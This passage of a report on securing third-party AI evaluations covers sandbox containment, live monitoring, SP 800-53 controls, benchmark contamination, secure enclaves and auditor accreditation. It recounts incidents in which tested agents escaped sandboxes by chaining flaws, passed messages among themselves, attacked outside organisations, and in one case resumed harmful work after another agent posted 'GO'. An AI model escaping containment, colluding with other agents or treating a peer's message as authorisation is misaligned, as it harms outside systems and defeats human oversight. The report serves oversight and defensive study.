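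Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. The monitor needs to know that scope because breaking into a machine is the purpose of such a test but would be a serious incident outside it. Anthropic's internal version of this monitor blocks an action before it runs. The evaluator also needs access to the model's written reasoning, so a developer that withholds this reasoning to protect its secrets makes containment harder.

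A sealed sandbox makes some tests less realistic, because human attackers look things up and download tools. An evaluator could copy the likely tools into the sandbox beforehand. It could also offer them through a package service, as OpenAI did, but the service then becomes part of the boundary. Each run would need a separate service that accepts no uploads and has no internet connection of its own.

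### Which existing controls applied

Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) say OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. SP 800-53 already contains several suitable controls. It does not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI in these tests, but the tests can be assessed against it.

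| SP 800-53 entry | What it requires | Lowest NIST baseline that includes it | Where it was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-6 | Set secure configurations, and document and approve exceptions | Low | Irregular's open connection |
| SA-9 | Make outside service providers meet security requirements, and monitor whether they do | Low | Developers' reliance on Irregular |
| IR-4 | Handle incidents from detection to recovery | Low | The signs OpenAI's staff saw in May |
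| SC-7(5) | Deny network traffic unless specifically allowed | Moderate | Irregular and AISI |
| SC-4 | Prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources | Moderate | Messages between OpenAI's agents |
| SI-4(4) | Monitor incoming and outgoing traffic for unusual activity | Moderate | All the incidents |
| SC-7(9) | Detect and deny outgoing traffic that threatens outside systems | None | All the incidents |
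| SC-44 | Provide an isolated environment for running suspicious code | None | All the incidents |

Irregular's case is the simplest. A firewall configured to meet SC-7(5) would have blocked the connection, and a check under CM-6 should have found it open. Under SA-9, the developers should have checked that the environment matched the agreement.

SC-7(5) alone would not have helped AISI, because an organisation that approves the whole internet as an exception still complies with it. AISI could have limited the agents' access to a few sites with the tools they needed, but one of those sites might still have let users post content, as the code-sharing site GitHub does.

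OpenAI had already blocked direct internet access and says it had tested the sandbox. Its agents still got through by combining previously unknown flaws. SC-4 describes what went wrong between the agents, but an administrator applying it would more likely think of leftover files than of programs looking for somewhere to leave messages. Monitoring the tests live would have been a more dependable protection.

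SC-7(9) best matches the harm in these cases because it protects other people's systems from the organisation's own, whereas most boundary controls protect the organisation from outsiders. However, none of NIST's baselines includes SC-7(9).

The sensitivity rating that decides which baseline applies causes another problem. A simulated company contains only invented data, whose loss would hurt nobody, so it may look low-risk, as Anthropic observes. An evaluator could rate it low in good faith and apply only the first three entries in the table. The evaluator would then not have to deny traffic by default around a model it had told to hack.

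### Misconfiguration or a missing category

One reading of the incidents in the summer of 2026 is that organisations failed at ordinary security. Irregular left a connection open, AISI gave its agents more access than they needed, and OpenAI lost track of a warning and ran its tests without its own monitors. These are all familiar mistakes with known remedies. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions). But a month later it also blamed the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning.

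The other reading is that the standards do not account for a model that acts. SP 800-53 has controls against malicious code and controls for authorised programs, which it treats as "processes acting on behalf of users". A model under test is an authorised program that may do what malicious code does. An ordinary installation script reports an error and stops when it cannot download a file, so the person who gives it access to a package service does not expect it to look for weaknesses in the service, as a model might.

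Insider-threat controls seem closer because an insider, like the tested model, has permission to be inside the system, though NIST defines an insider as a person. The catalogue suggests that staff training should cover warning signs such as long-term job dissatisfaction, unexplained access to money and attempts to obtain information that the job does not require. The last of these signs also applies to a model, but background checks, confidentiality agreements and exit interviews do not.

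The EU Code's wider definition of insider threats covers models that copy themselves out of secure storage. The models in Anthropic's three incidents attacked other organisations without copying their weights out of storage.

The draft SL5 standard leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against hostile states already provide much of the same protection. This is largely true of network defences. The draft's air gap would have cut off internet access in all of these incidents, but it would also have removed the realism AISI wanted.

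A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a human colleague under rules that require a second opinion, such as two-person approval under AC-3(2). In one case, an OpenAI agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. An evaluation platform that uses agents to approve each other's actions would need to require at least one human approval.

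The first reading explains more of the incidents. Denying traffic by default and watching the runs live would probably have prevented the Irregular cases and shortened the other two. The second reading helps explain why several organisations with capable security teams left out these basic measures. They judged their test environments by the data inside, which was fictional. Rating a platform by what the model could do to outsiders would put a hacking test in the moderate or high category from the start. NIST could build this approach into its planned overlays for agents.

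## Protecting test questions and weights from each other's owners

A sandbox can contain a model during a test, but it does not hide the test questions from the model's developer. When an evaluator queries a closed model remotely, each prompt reaches the developer's servers as readable text, and the developer could store it or train on it. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights.

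Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs some information that the other wants to keep private. In a biology test, for example, the evaluator needs to run the model, and the developer needs to see enough of the failed questions to fix the weakness. Bucknall and colleagues argue that research on outside access has concentrated on the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's.

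### What leaked questions do to a score

Contamination means that test questions or answers have entered a model's training data. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from experiments that contaminate models on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. It averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks, against 42.5 per cent for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and 61.2 per cent for a version trained on 1.2 million. Contamination therefore produced more than half the gain that came from training on 80 times as many ordinary examples.

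Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, separated the effect of a leak from everything else that makes a question easy. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming and database tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the question. Two versions of each model received the facts for opposite halves of the tasks. On tasks whose facts it had not seen, a model could only guess, and scored about 25 per cent. Seeing the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task.

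Rewording the questions hardly reduced the gain, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after Singh changed the structure of the database or the program's interface. An evaluator who suspects a leak therefore can't fix the test by paraphrasing it. But each fact appeared 64 times in Singh's training data, while an accidental leak might add a question to a model's training data only once. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained very small models on up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

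Contamination also occurs in models that people use. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four base models, which have not yet had the training that makes them useful assistants. The researchers gave each model a question and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write other questions from the same benchmarks, with their answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, and copied a typing error.

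When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. The drop probably exaggerates how inflated the original score was, because the model might have solved many of those questions without having seen them. Two of the other models lost only about 1.5 points.

HumanEval has been on the internet for years, so its leak is weak evidence of how well evaluators keep secrets. Another result in the same paper is more worrying for evaluators. One task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions include no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in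 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so in one. An automatic judge made these counts, which don't show how the rules reached the model.

The ERNIE result is unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 47 public models and finds that contamination mostly raises their scores by similar amounts. This matters little to a customer choosing between two models, but it is often a problem for a safety evaluator, who must determine whether one model has passed a fixed threshold.

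Whether a leak makes a model look more or less dangerous than it is also depends on the test. If questions about dangerous biology leak, the model may look more capable than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. If the prompts for a test of refusals leak, the developer could train the model to refuse exactly those prompts, deliberately or by accident, which would make the model look safer than it is.

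### Questions and findings that help an attacker

Some questions would be dangerous to publish even if no model trained on them. Bucknall and colleagues note that a test of hacking or another national-security subject may itself contain harmful information. A good question about a dangerous procedure reveals which step experts consider difficult, and the marking guide explains how to do it. The transcripts can be more dangerous still, because a helpful-only model may have answered correctly.

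The developer needs some findings, such as prompts that get past its filters, to fix the weaknesses they reveal. Evaluators therefore have to share their most sensitive results with the developer but withhold the rest of the test. They may also want to hide the scoring method, since a developer who knows exactly what earns a point can train the model to earn it.

### What contracts and deletion take on trust

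Evaluators have usually protected their questions with contracts and a few simple precautions. Each one leaves something that the evaluator cannot check.

| Protection | How it works | What the evaluator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | The contract forbids the developer to train on the prompts | The developer's staff and automated systems all follow it |
| Zero retention | The developer discards prompts and replies once it has answered | No log, temporary store or backup keeps a copy |
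| Reserve set | The evaluator holds back some questions for a later test | The reserve questions are as hard as the ones already used |
| Deletion on request | Each side erases the other's material by a fixed date | The other side has found every copy |

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) accepts that contracts and zero-retention terms have long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential, but argues that these measures can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, a developer might switch off its ordinary request log but forget a debugging tool that saves every request that causes an error. Months later, another team might collect those saved requests as training data without knowing where they came from.

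Zero retention also conflicts with the logging that protects the model. Under strict zero retention, the developer in the three-week biology test could not keep the full request text that its reviewer needs. The two sides could compromise by encrypting the log with two keys, each side holding one, and opening it only if an alarm goes off. The evaluator would still have to trust that the developer made no other copy before encrypting it.

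ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes a series of puzzle tests for AI, deals with the problem by keeping a "semi-private" set of questions for testing closed models and a separate set that it holds back completely. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set because the model was available only through an API run by its developer. The practice has continued. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) takes its ARC-AGI-2 score from ARC Prize's leaderboard and states that the set was semi-private, whereas Google itself calculated the model's score on another test, Humanity's Last Exam.

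This limits the damage from a leak, because ARC Prize would still have unexposed questions. But the best-protected questions then cannot be used to test the leading closed models. *M-GATE* (2026) presents a test of grammar and translation that uses another common arrangement. Its questions stay private, and the public sees only a leaderboard and some examples that are not in the live test. The paper also notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it.

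Keeping some questions in reserve can help an evaluator detect leaks. If a model does much better on questions its developer has already received than on reserve questions of equal difficulty, the old ones may have leaked. This check is crude when the sets are small. With 200 questions in each set, an uncontaminated model that gets about half of each right could easily show a gap of up to 10 points by chance, which is about as large as the biggest effect Singh measured. To detect a gap of 5 points with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 800 questions in each set. Sending the reserve questions to the model through the API also exposes them, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next check.

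A developer can also gain an advantage on a secret test by taking it many times, even without seeing the questions. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that one company tried 27 private versions of a model on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena and published the best result. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting how many versions a developer may submit and reporting every score.

### What the general standards require

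SP 800-53 covers the life of a document in several controls. RA-2 requires an organisation to rate the sensitivity of the information in a system, and SI-12 requires it to manage and keep information in line with the law and its own policies. AU-11 requires it to keep logs for a period it chooses. MP-6 requires it to wipe storage media at the end of the document's life.

The ISO/IEC 27001 annex has similar controls for classifying information (5.12), labelling it (5.13) and deleting it when the organisation no longer needs it (8.10). It also has a control on "test information" (8.33), but this is meant for data for testing software, such as copies of customer records. SOC 2 covers the identification and disposal of confidential information only in its optional confidentiality category.

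None of the three treats contamination as a breach. Security standards define a breach mainly as unauthorized access, or as loss or alteration of information. But the evaluator authorized the developer to receive the prompts, so nobody gains unauthorized access if the developer's training system later collects them. The prompts may never leave the company, and the evaluator's own copy is unchanged. An auditor could therefore find every control working even though the test had lost its value.

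The contract therefore has to define what counts as an incident. It could treat any use of the prompts in training as one, give the developer a few days to report it, and require a list of the affected models. Deleting the stored prompts would prevent further use but would not remove what a model had already learned from them, so the evaluator would have to replace the questions and attach a warning to the affected scores.

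Ordinary labels such as "internal" and "confidential" also don't show whether a leak would spoil a test or help someone do harm. Leaked arithmetic questions could harm nobody, but they would no longer be a useful test. A filter bypass might be worthless as a test after the developer has fixed the filter, yet still work against another company's model. The evaluator should rate the two kinds of harm separately. For the three-week biology test, which had 2,000 questions, the ratings might look like this.

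| Material | Harm if it leaks | Who may have it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Inflated scores; some help to an attacker | The three testers; the developer's servers, without storage or training | When the evaluator retires the test |
| Answers and marking guide | Inflated scores; more help to an attacker | The evaluator only | When the evaluator retires the test |
| Transcripts | Help to an attacker; loss of both sides' secrets | The three testers, and a reviewer both sides accept | 60 days after the final report, apart from agreed samples |
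| Prompts that defeat the filters | Immediate misuse | The testers and named staff who repair the filters | After the developer has fixed the weakness and the evaluator has retested it |
| Summary scores | Little, unless they point to a particular weakness | Both sides, then the public | No deadline |

### Approving code instead of sharing data

An evaluator can sometimes get results without either side giving the other its data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration in which an outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 training documents held by the research group EleutherAI without reading any of them. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops PySyft, free software for this kind of work. The evaluator wrote a search program using invented sample data and sent the program to EleutherAI. Staff there read and approved it, ran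 it on the real documents, and checked the results before returning a summary.

The search looked for three common biological agents and flagged about 60 documents. For one agent, the respiratory virus RSV, only 11 per cent of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 40 per cent of the relevant ones. An evaluator who sees only a summary will find it hard to notice or correct such errors. OpenMined recommends first measuring the program's accuracy on other data.

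The evaluator also had to trust that EleutherAI had run the approved program on the promised documents. OpenMined left proving this to future work. A secure enclave, the processor mode that encrypts memory, is meant to provide that proof.

### How a secure enclave works

Suppose a developer and an evaluator rent one machine with an enclave from a cloud company to run the developer's model on the evaluator's questions. Neither wants to show its file to the other or to the cloud company. Trask and colleagues describe the following procedure.

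1. **Encrypt the memory.** When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk. An administrator at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops.

2. **Measure the software.** Each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before starting it, from the firmware to the operating system to the test program. Changing a single character in any layer would change its hash.

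3. **Produce a signed report.** The processor puts the hashes in a report and signs it with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. This is remote attestation. Each party sends a random number that must appear in its report, so nobody can reuse an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which lets each party set up an encrypted connection to that enclave and no other machine.

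4. **Compare, then release the data.** Each party checks the hashes against the values it expects. If the software is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anybody can compile it and confirm those values. Only if everything matches does the developer send the weights and the evaluator send the questions.

5. **Approve the code.** Both parties read the programs that will handle their data, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.

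6. **Release the results and shut down.** The enclave sends the agreed output to the agreed recipient. It then switches off and erases the rest.

The party that rents the machine can turn it off at any time but has no other special power. The operating system also needs changes, because an administrator who logged in remotely could alter the software after the enclave produced its report.

Step 5 is awkward if the code is also secret, as the code that runs a leading model usually is. Trask and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive lines and using a separate tool to guarantee that they call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. For example, the list could include a public machine-learning library's function for adding two tables of numbers, but not a function that opens a network connection. The evaluator would know that the hidden code could not send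 the questions out, without learning how the model works.

### Two trials

OpenMined first tried the method across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of real secrets. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the signed reports.

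The test was meant to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation, so the time people took mattered more than the speed of the chip. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. The participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would not be for an unreleased model.

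On 27 August 2026, Google announced a trial with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam in which the student must not see the questions beforehand. The trial ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model from Google DeepMind, in an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud. PySyft managed the approvals.

Two evaluators took part. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. These came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed that set. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore.

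OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a trial in which Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the responses. A "results only" arrangement can therefore still give evaluators the full text of every answer, which suits those who want people to judge the answers. Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the trial is evidence about the procedure and not about the model's safety.

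### What the guarantee rests on

Trask and colleagues write that the method gives "cryptographic guarantees" that the evaluator's prompts stay hidden from the model's owner. Such a guarantee is stronger than a promise, but the limitations they list show how much the evaluators still had to trust Google.

Within the project, Google could not rewrite the software that runs Gemini to use only public components, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. They could compare the operating system's hash with the one Google had published, but could not fully confirm which source code had produced it. Google's own services also signed and verified the report meant to prove what the machine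 was running.

These gaps matter more here than in an ordinary use of an enclave. A bank using one wants to protect its data from the cloud company, and assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer will not conspire against it. In this trial, the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from Google, which owned the model, operated the cloud and checked the report. Google took much less risk, since its weights stayed in its own data centre. The 2024 trial separated these roles better by having Nvidia and Microsoft check the reports, though nothing in it was secret.

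The evaluators still got more protection than an API would have given them. With an API, the developer receives the prompts and has to remember not to keep them. To get the prompts in this trial, somebody at Google would have had to hide a leak in the uninspected code or tamper with the cloud's security. Accidental contamination, the danger Trask and colleagues stress most, was therefore much less likely, but a determined insider might still have obtained the prompts.

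Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical access. In 2025, academic researchers showed that a person who can open a server can attach inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory and extract secrets from an enclave, in some cases including the keys that sign the reports. With such a key, an attacker could produce a genuine-looking report for a machine with no protection, and an evaluator who checked everything correctly would still send the test questions to that machine.

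Whoever hosts the machine that runs the enclave therefore has an advantage. The test questions are more exposed if the developer hosts it, and the weights are more exposed if the evaluator does. A sensible response is to put the machine in a guarded building that neither side runs and let both inspect it before the test.

### Larger models and harder tests

The trial used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for which Google had already published results in May. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 1 TB model in the bandwidth examples would need at least 13 for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues say their next step is groups of machines with encrypted connections. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that its newer B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight chips together. Eight of these chips have enough memory for a 1 TB model, but a larger one would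 need several such systems. The reports on the 2024 trial also warn that the timing of messages between chips might reveal details of the model.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle, although most of the evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Neither trial measured the loss of speed, and both relied on Nvidia's figure of less than 5 per cent. Nvidia now claims that its newer chips reach up to 98 per cent of their normal speed when running models in this mode. It also says that jobs made up of many small tasks slow down more, so a white-box study that repeatedly stops the model to examine it might lose more speed than a plain set of questions. In both trials, agreements and code review took far more effort than computing did.

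A double-blind test also prevents the developer from monitoring the evaluator. If the enclave contained a helpful-only model, someone at the evaluator could ask it for help with a real attack without the developer seeing the request. The approved code could limit the number of queries and include an automatic monitor that alerts the developer without revealing the transcript. But the evaluator would have to let the monitor read its questions, and the developer would be unable to check an alert against the transcript.

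Tests of hacking skills fit even less well, because an agent needs tools, simulated machines and someone to monitor its reasoning. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help with containment: if a model altered its own test program, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. An ordinary enclave would not do this by itself because, according to Nvidia, the check typically happens once, at startup. The enclave would have to measure its software repeatedly during the run and shut down if the hash changed. Even then, the check would miss an attack on another company through an approved connection, because the enclave's software would be unchanged.

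For now, enclaves work best for a fixed list of sensitive questions. An evaluator could run a few hundred reserve questions in an enclave and the remaining tests through an API, then use the enclave score to check the API scores.

### Whether an auditor would accept the report

An ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report may not cover a cluster built last week. An enclave's signed remote attestation report could fill that gap, because it identifies the software on a particular machine when the test starts. It proves that the software is the expected version, but not that the software is free of flaws, and it doesn't cover the staff, the building or the laptop on which the evaluator wrote the questions.

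The general standards do not prevent an auditor from accepting such a report, but they give it no special status. The closest control in SP 800-53 is IA-3(4), which lets a system identify a device by its known configuration, for instance by checking a hash. None of NIST's baselines includes it, and it covers which devices may connect, not whether a test stayed confidential. ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 criteria do not mention remote attestation.

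Security documents written for AI come closer to addressing this problem. The EU Code's measures for protecting weights in use include remote attestation, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires AI chips to support it. But both treat attestation as a way to protect the model, and neither explains how an evaluator could use an attestation report to show that its questions remained secret.

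Companies that sell enclave software are trying to create a common format for attestation records. OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE in August, a specification it developed with AMD, Intel and others and contributed to the Linux Foundation. A TRACE record would combine the hardware's signed report with a list of the policies in force, the classes of data involved and the tools an AI agent used. That would be more useful to an auditor than a page of hashes, but the announcement is a vendor's press release, and no standard in this field requires anyone to accept the record. A developer and an evaluator who want to rely on remote attestation must therefore agree in their contract on which chips they trust, who checks the report, which hashes count as a match, and what happens to the test if a researcher breaks the security of that kind of chip soon afterwards.

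## Checking an evaluator's security, and what the requirements cost

An enclave can prove which software one machine is running, but somebody still has to assess the evaluator's staff, laptops and procedures. The EU Code leaves that assessment to the developer. Several existing checks could help, each examining something different.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it examines | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
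| Security review before access | The developer | The systems for one planned test | The reviewer is also the company being tested |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 report | Certification body or accounting firm | Whatever the evaluator put in scope | The test cluster may be out of scope |
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | Accreditation body | Competence at named tests, and confidentiality | No specific technical defences |
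| AEF-1 | The evaluator, in its own report | The conditions of the test | Readers rely on the evaluator's account |
| Government clearance | A security agency | People and buildings that handle classified material | Needs a government sponsor |

### The developer's own review

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) expects assessors to show, before they receive information, that they can protect it. The developer usually judges whether they can, and its review can be more precise than any certificate. For the three-week biology test, the developer's security staff could ask which machines will store the transcripts, then log in as a tester and try to open a model the agreement doesn't cover.

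But the developer then decides both whether an evaluator is secure and whether it gets access to the model. A developer that disliked an evaluator's last report could set a security requirement that a small nonprofit cannot meet, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security was the real reason.

Each developer also repeats the work, so an evaluator with five clients may have to answer five questionnaires about the same servers. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may lack staff with the experience or time to set up safeguards for outsiders. They suggest common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a single liaison at the developer to coordinate each test.

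### Accreditation as a testing laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, including those that test drinking water or car parts. An accreditation body sends technical experts to judge whether a laboratory can carry out particular tests competently. This goes further than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers how an organisation manages security but not whether its test results are reliable.

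The standard's confidentiality clause requires the laboratory to make legally enforceable commitments about all the information it obtains or creates during its work. Staff and contractors must keep that information secret. Other clauses require the laboratory to protect the items it tests until it returns or disposes of them, and to guard its data systems against unauthorised access and tampering. An evaluator could treat a borrowed checkpoint as a test item, but the standard does not prescribe encryption, egress limits or two-person approval.

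The clause is also based on the assumption that the client owns the findings. The laboratory must tell the client in advance what it intends to publish, and everything else is confidential unless the two agree otherwise. This is reasonable when a factory sends in a steel sample, but an AI evaluator may want to warn the public about its client's product, so its contract would have to reserve the right to publish.

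Accreditation also works best with settled test methods, which this field lacks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says people don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An accreditation body could confirm that an evaluator follows its written method, but it would struggle to establish whether the method measures danger correctly.

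NIST's laboratory programme uses ISO/IEC 17025 to accredit companies that test encryption products, and adds requirements specific to that work. A similar programme for AI evaluators could fill in the missing security details by adding rules on weights, keys and containment.

### AEF-1 and clearance

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers can then see how much freedom the evaluators had, but a developer deciding whether to send them a model would still need separate evidence that their servers are secure.

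Evaluators need security clearance when a test involves state secrets. A question that checks whether a model knows how to build a nuclear weapon may be classified, so only cleared people can write it or mark the answer. In the United States, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company before its premises can be cleared, and the staff who need access must normally be US citizens. This excludes many academics and most foreign evaluators. Clearance also gives the government a say in what the evaluator may publish.

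The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its best practice document (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The network could in time help evaluators gain recognition across borders, but the document does not accredit anyone.

### Assurance levels

An outside auditor can also check the developer's security, which requires seeing some of the company's most sensitive documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which express how much confidence an audit deserves. They are separate from the similarly named access levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe how much of a model an evaluator can reach.

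Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk, including information security. Suppose a developer claims that no more than 20 people can copy its weights, as RAND recommends for SL3. The last column of the table below shows how an auditor at each level might test that claim.

| Level | Description | Possible evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The access policy and a list of names supplied by the company |
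| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of the organisation | Permission records and logs, compared with interviews |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted; not yet feasible | Direct queries of live systems, and a search for unlisted copies |
| AAL-4 | Able to rule out materially significant deception; not yet feasible | Proof that no hidden machine or account holds another copy |

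Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. A company that wanted to mislead the auditor could leave a name off the list at AAL-1, but at AAL-2 it would also have to falsify the logs or hope that nobody compared the two.

Better evidence of security is also more dangerous to hold. For example, a foreign intelligence service could use a full list of people who can copy the weights to decide whom to bribe. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing such material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. For material too sensitive to share directly, they suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it.

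The investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows a risk in that last idea. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers, wrote that their AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A summary with those faults could hide a serious weakness, and an auditor without access to the original could not correct it.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts they rest on change. The finding about the 20 people would expire once the developer opened a second cluster with its own administrators. An ISO certificate, by contrast, is valid for three years.

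The paper recommends checking the auditors themselves through an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, would oversee the programme and could revoke accreditation. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system, though contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

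Such oversight also creates a security problem. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends that professional associations vet their members, investigate complaints and expel offenders. It also suggests that membership agreements could let the overseers see client information. An overseer would then hold material from many evaluators and, through them, from many developers, so it would need at least as much protection as the organisations it inspects.

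### Laws on audits and auditors

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, starting in 2028. California's legislature has also considered two bills about who may check AI companies. SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register and giving people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

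Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord was a sign that no federal regulation would follow for now.

The main provisions of these four measures cover whether an audit happens and who may perform it. They do not set a technical baseline for how auditors store weights, logs or credentials. A developer could use a register to confirm that an auditor exists, and perhaps to see whether anyone has complained about it, but would learn little about how secure the auditor's servers are.

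Compulsory audits would still change the bargaining over security. A developer can cancel a voluntary test if it finds the evaluator insecure, but if the law requires an audit, it has to find a more secure auditor, pay for improvements or let the auditor work on the developer's equipment. Unless the law set a minimum standard, the developer could also choose a careless auditor that asks few questions.

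### How much access evaluators get

No public register records how long outside evaluators spend with each model. Most figures come from companies' reports on their own models. Charnock and colleagues reviewed these reports for their January 2026 paper and found that evaluators typically had days rather than weeks, and that access varied from one test to the next. They saw some improvement in recent evaluations, with longer periods and access to the models' written reasoning.

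Some companies do not name their testers, so outsiders cannot ask about those testers' security. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one respondent preferred not to disclose who had evaluated its model. OpenAI, by contrast, listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

Access has grown quickly for a few organisations since the summer of 2026. The table shows the arrangements with the clearest published terms.

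| Arrangement | Team and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI | Three researchers, six days on site | Records of the incident | Public report |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No prior approval; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints and training records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
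| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected evaluations | Its own report, without results on internal-only models |

OpenAI initially gave the Hugging Face investigators two days, then invited them back twice. Transluce's six weeks exceed the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set for AL3, but Transluce does not mention activations or gradients, which AL3 also includes, in its announcement. Transluce will also see some internal documents that a remote tester would not, so a single access level describes its access poorly.

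### What certification costs a small organisation

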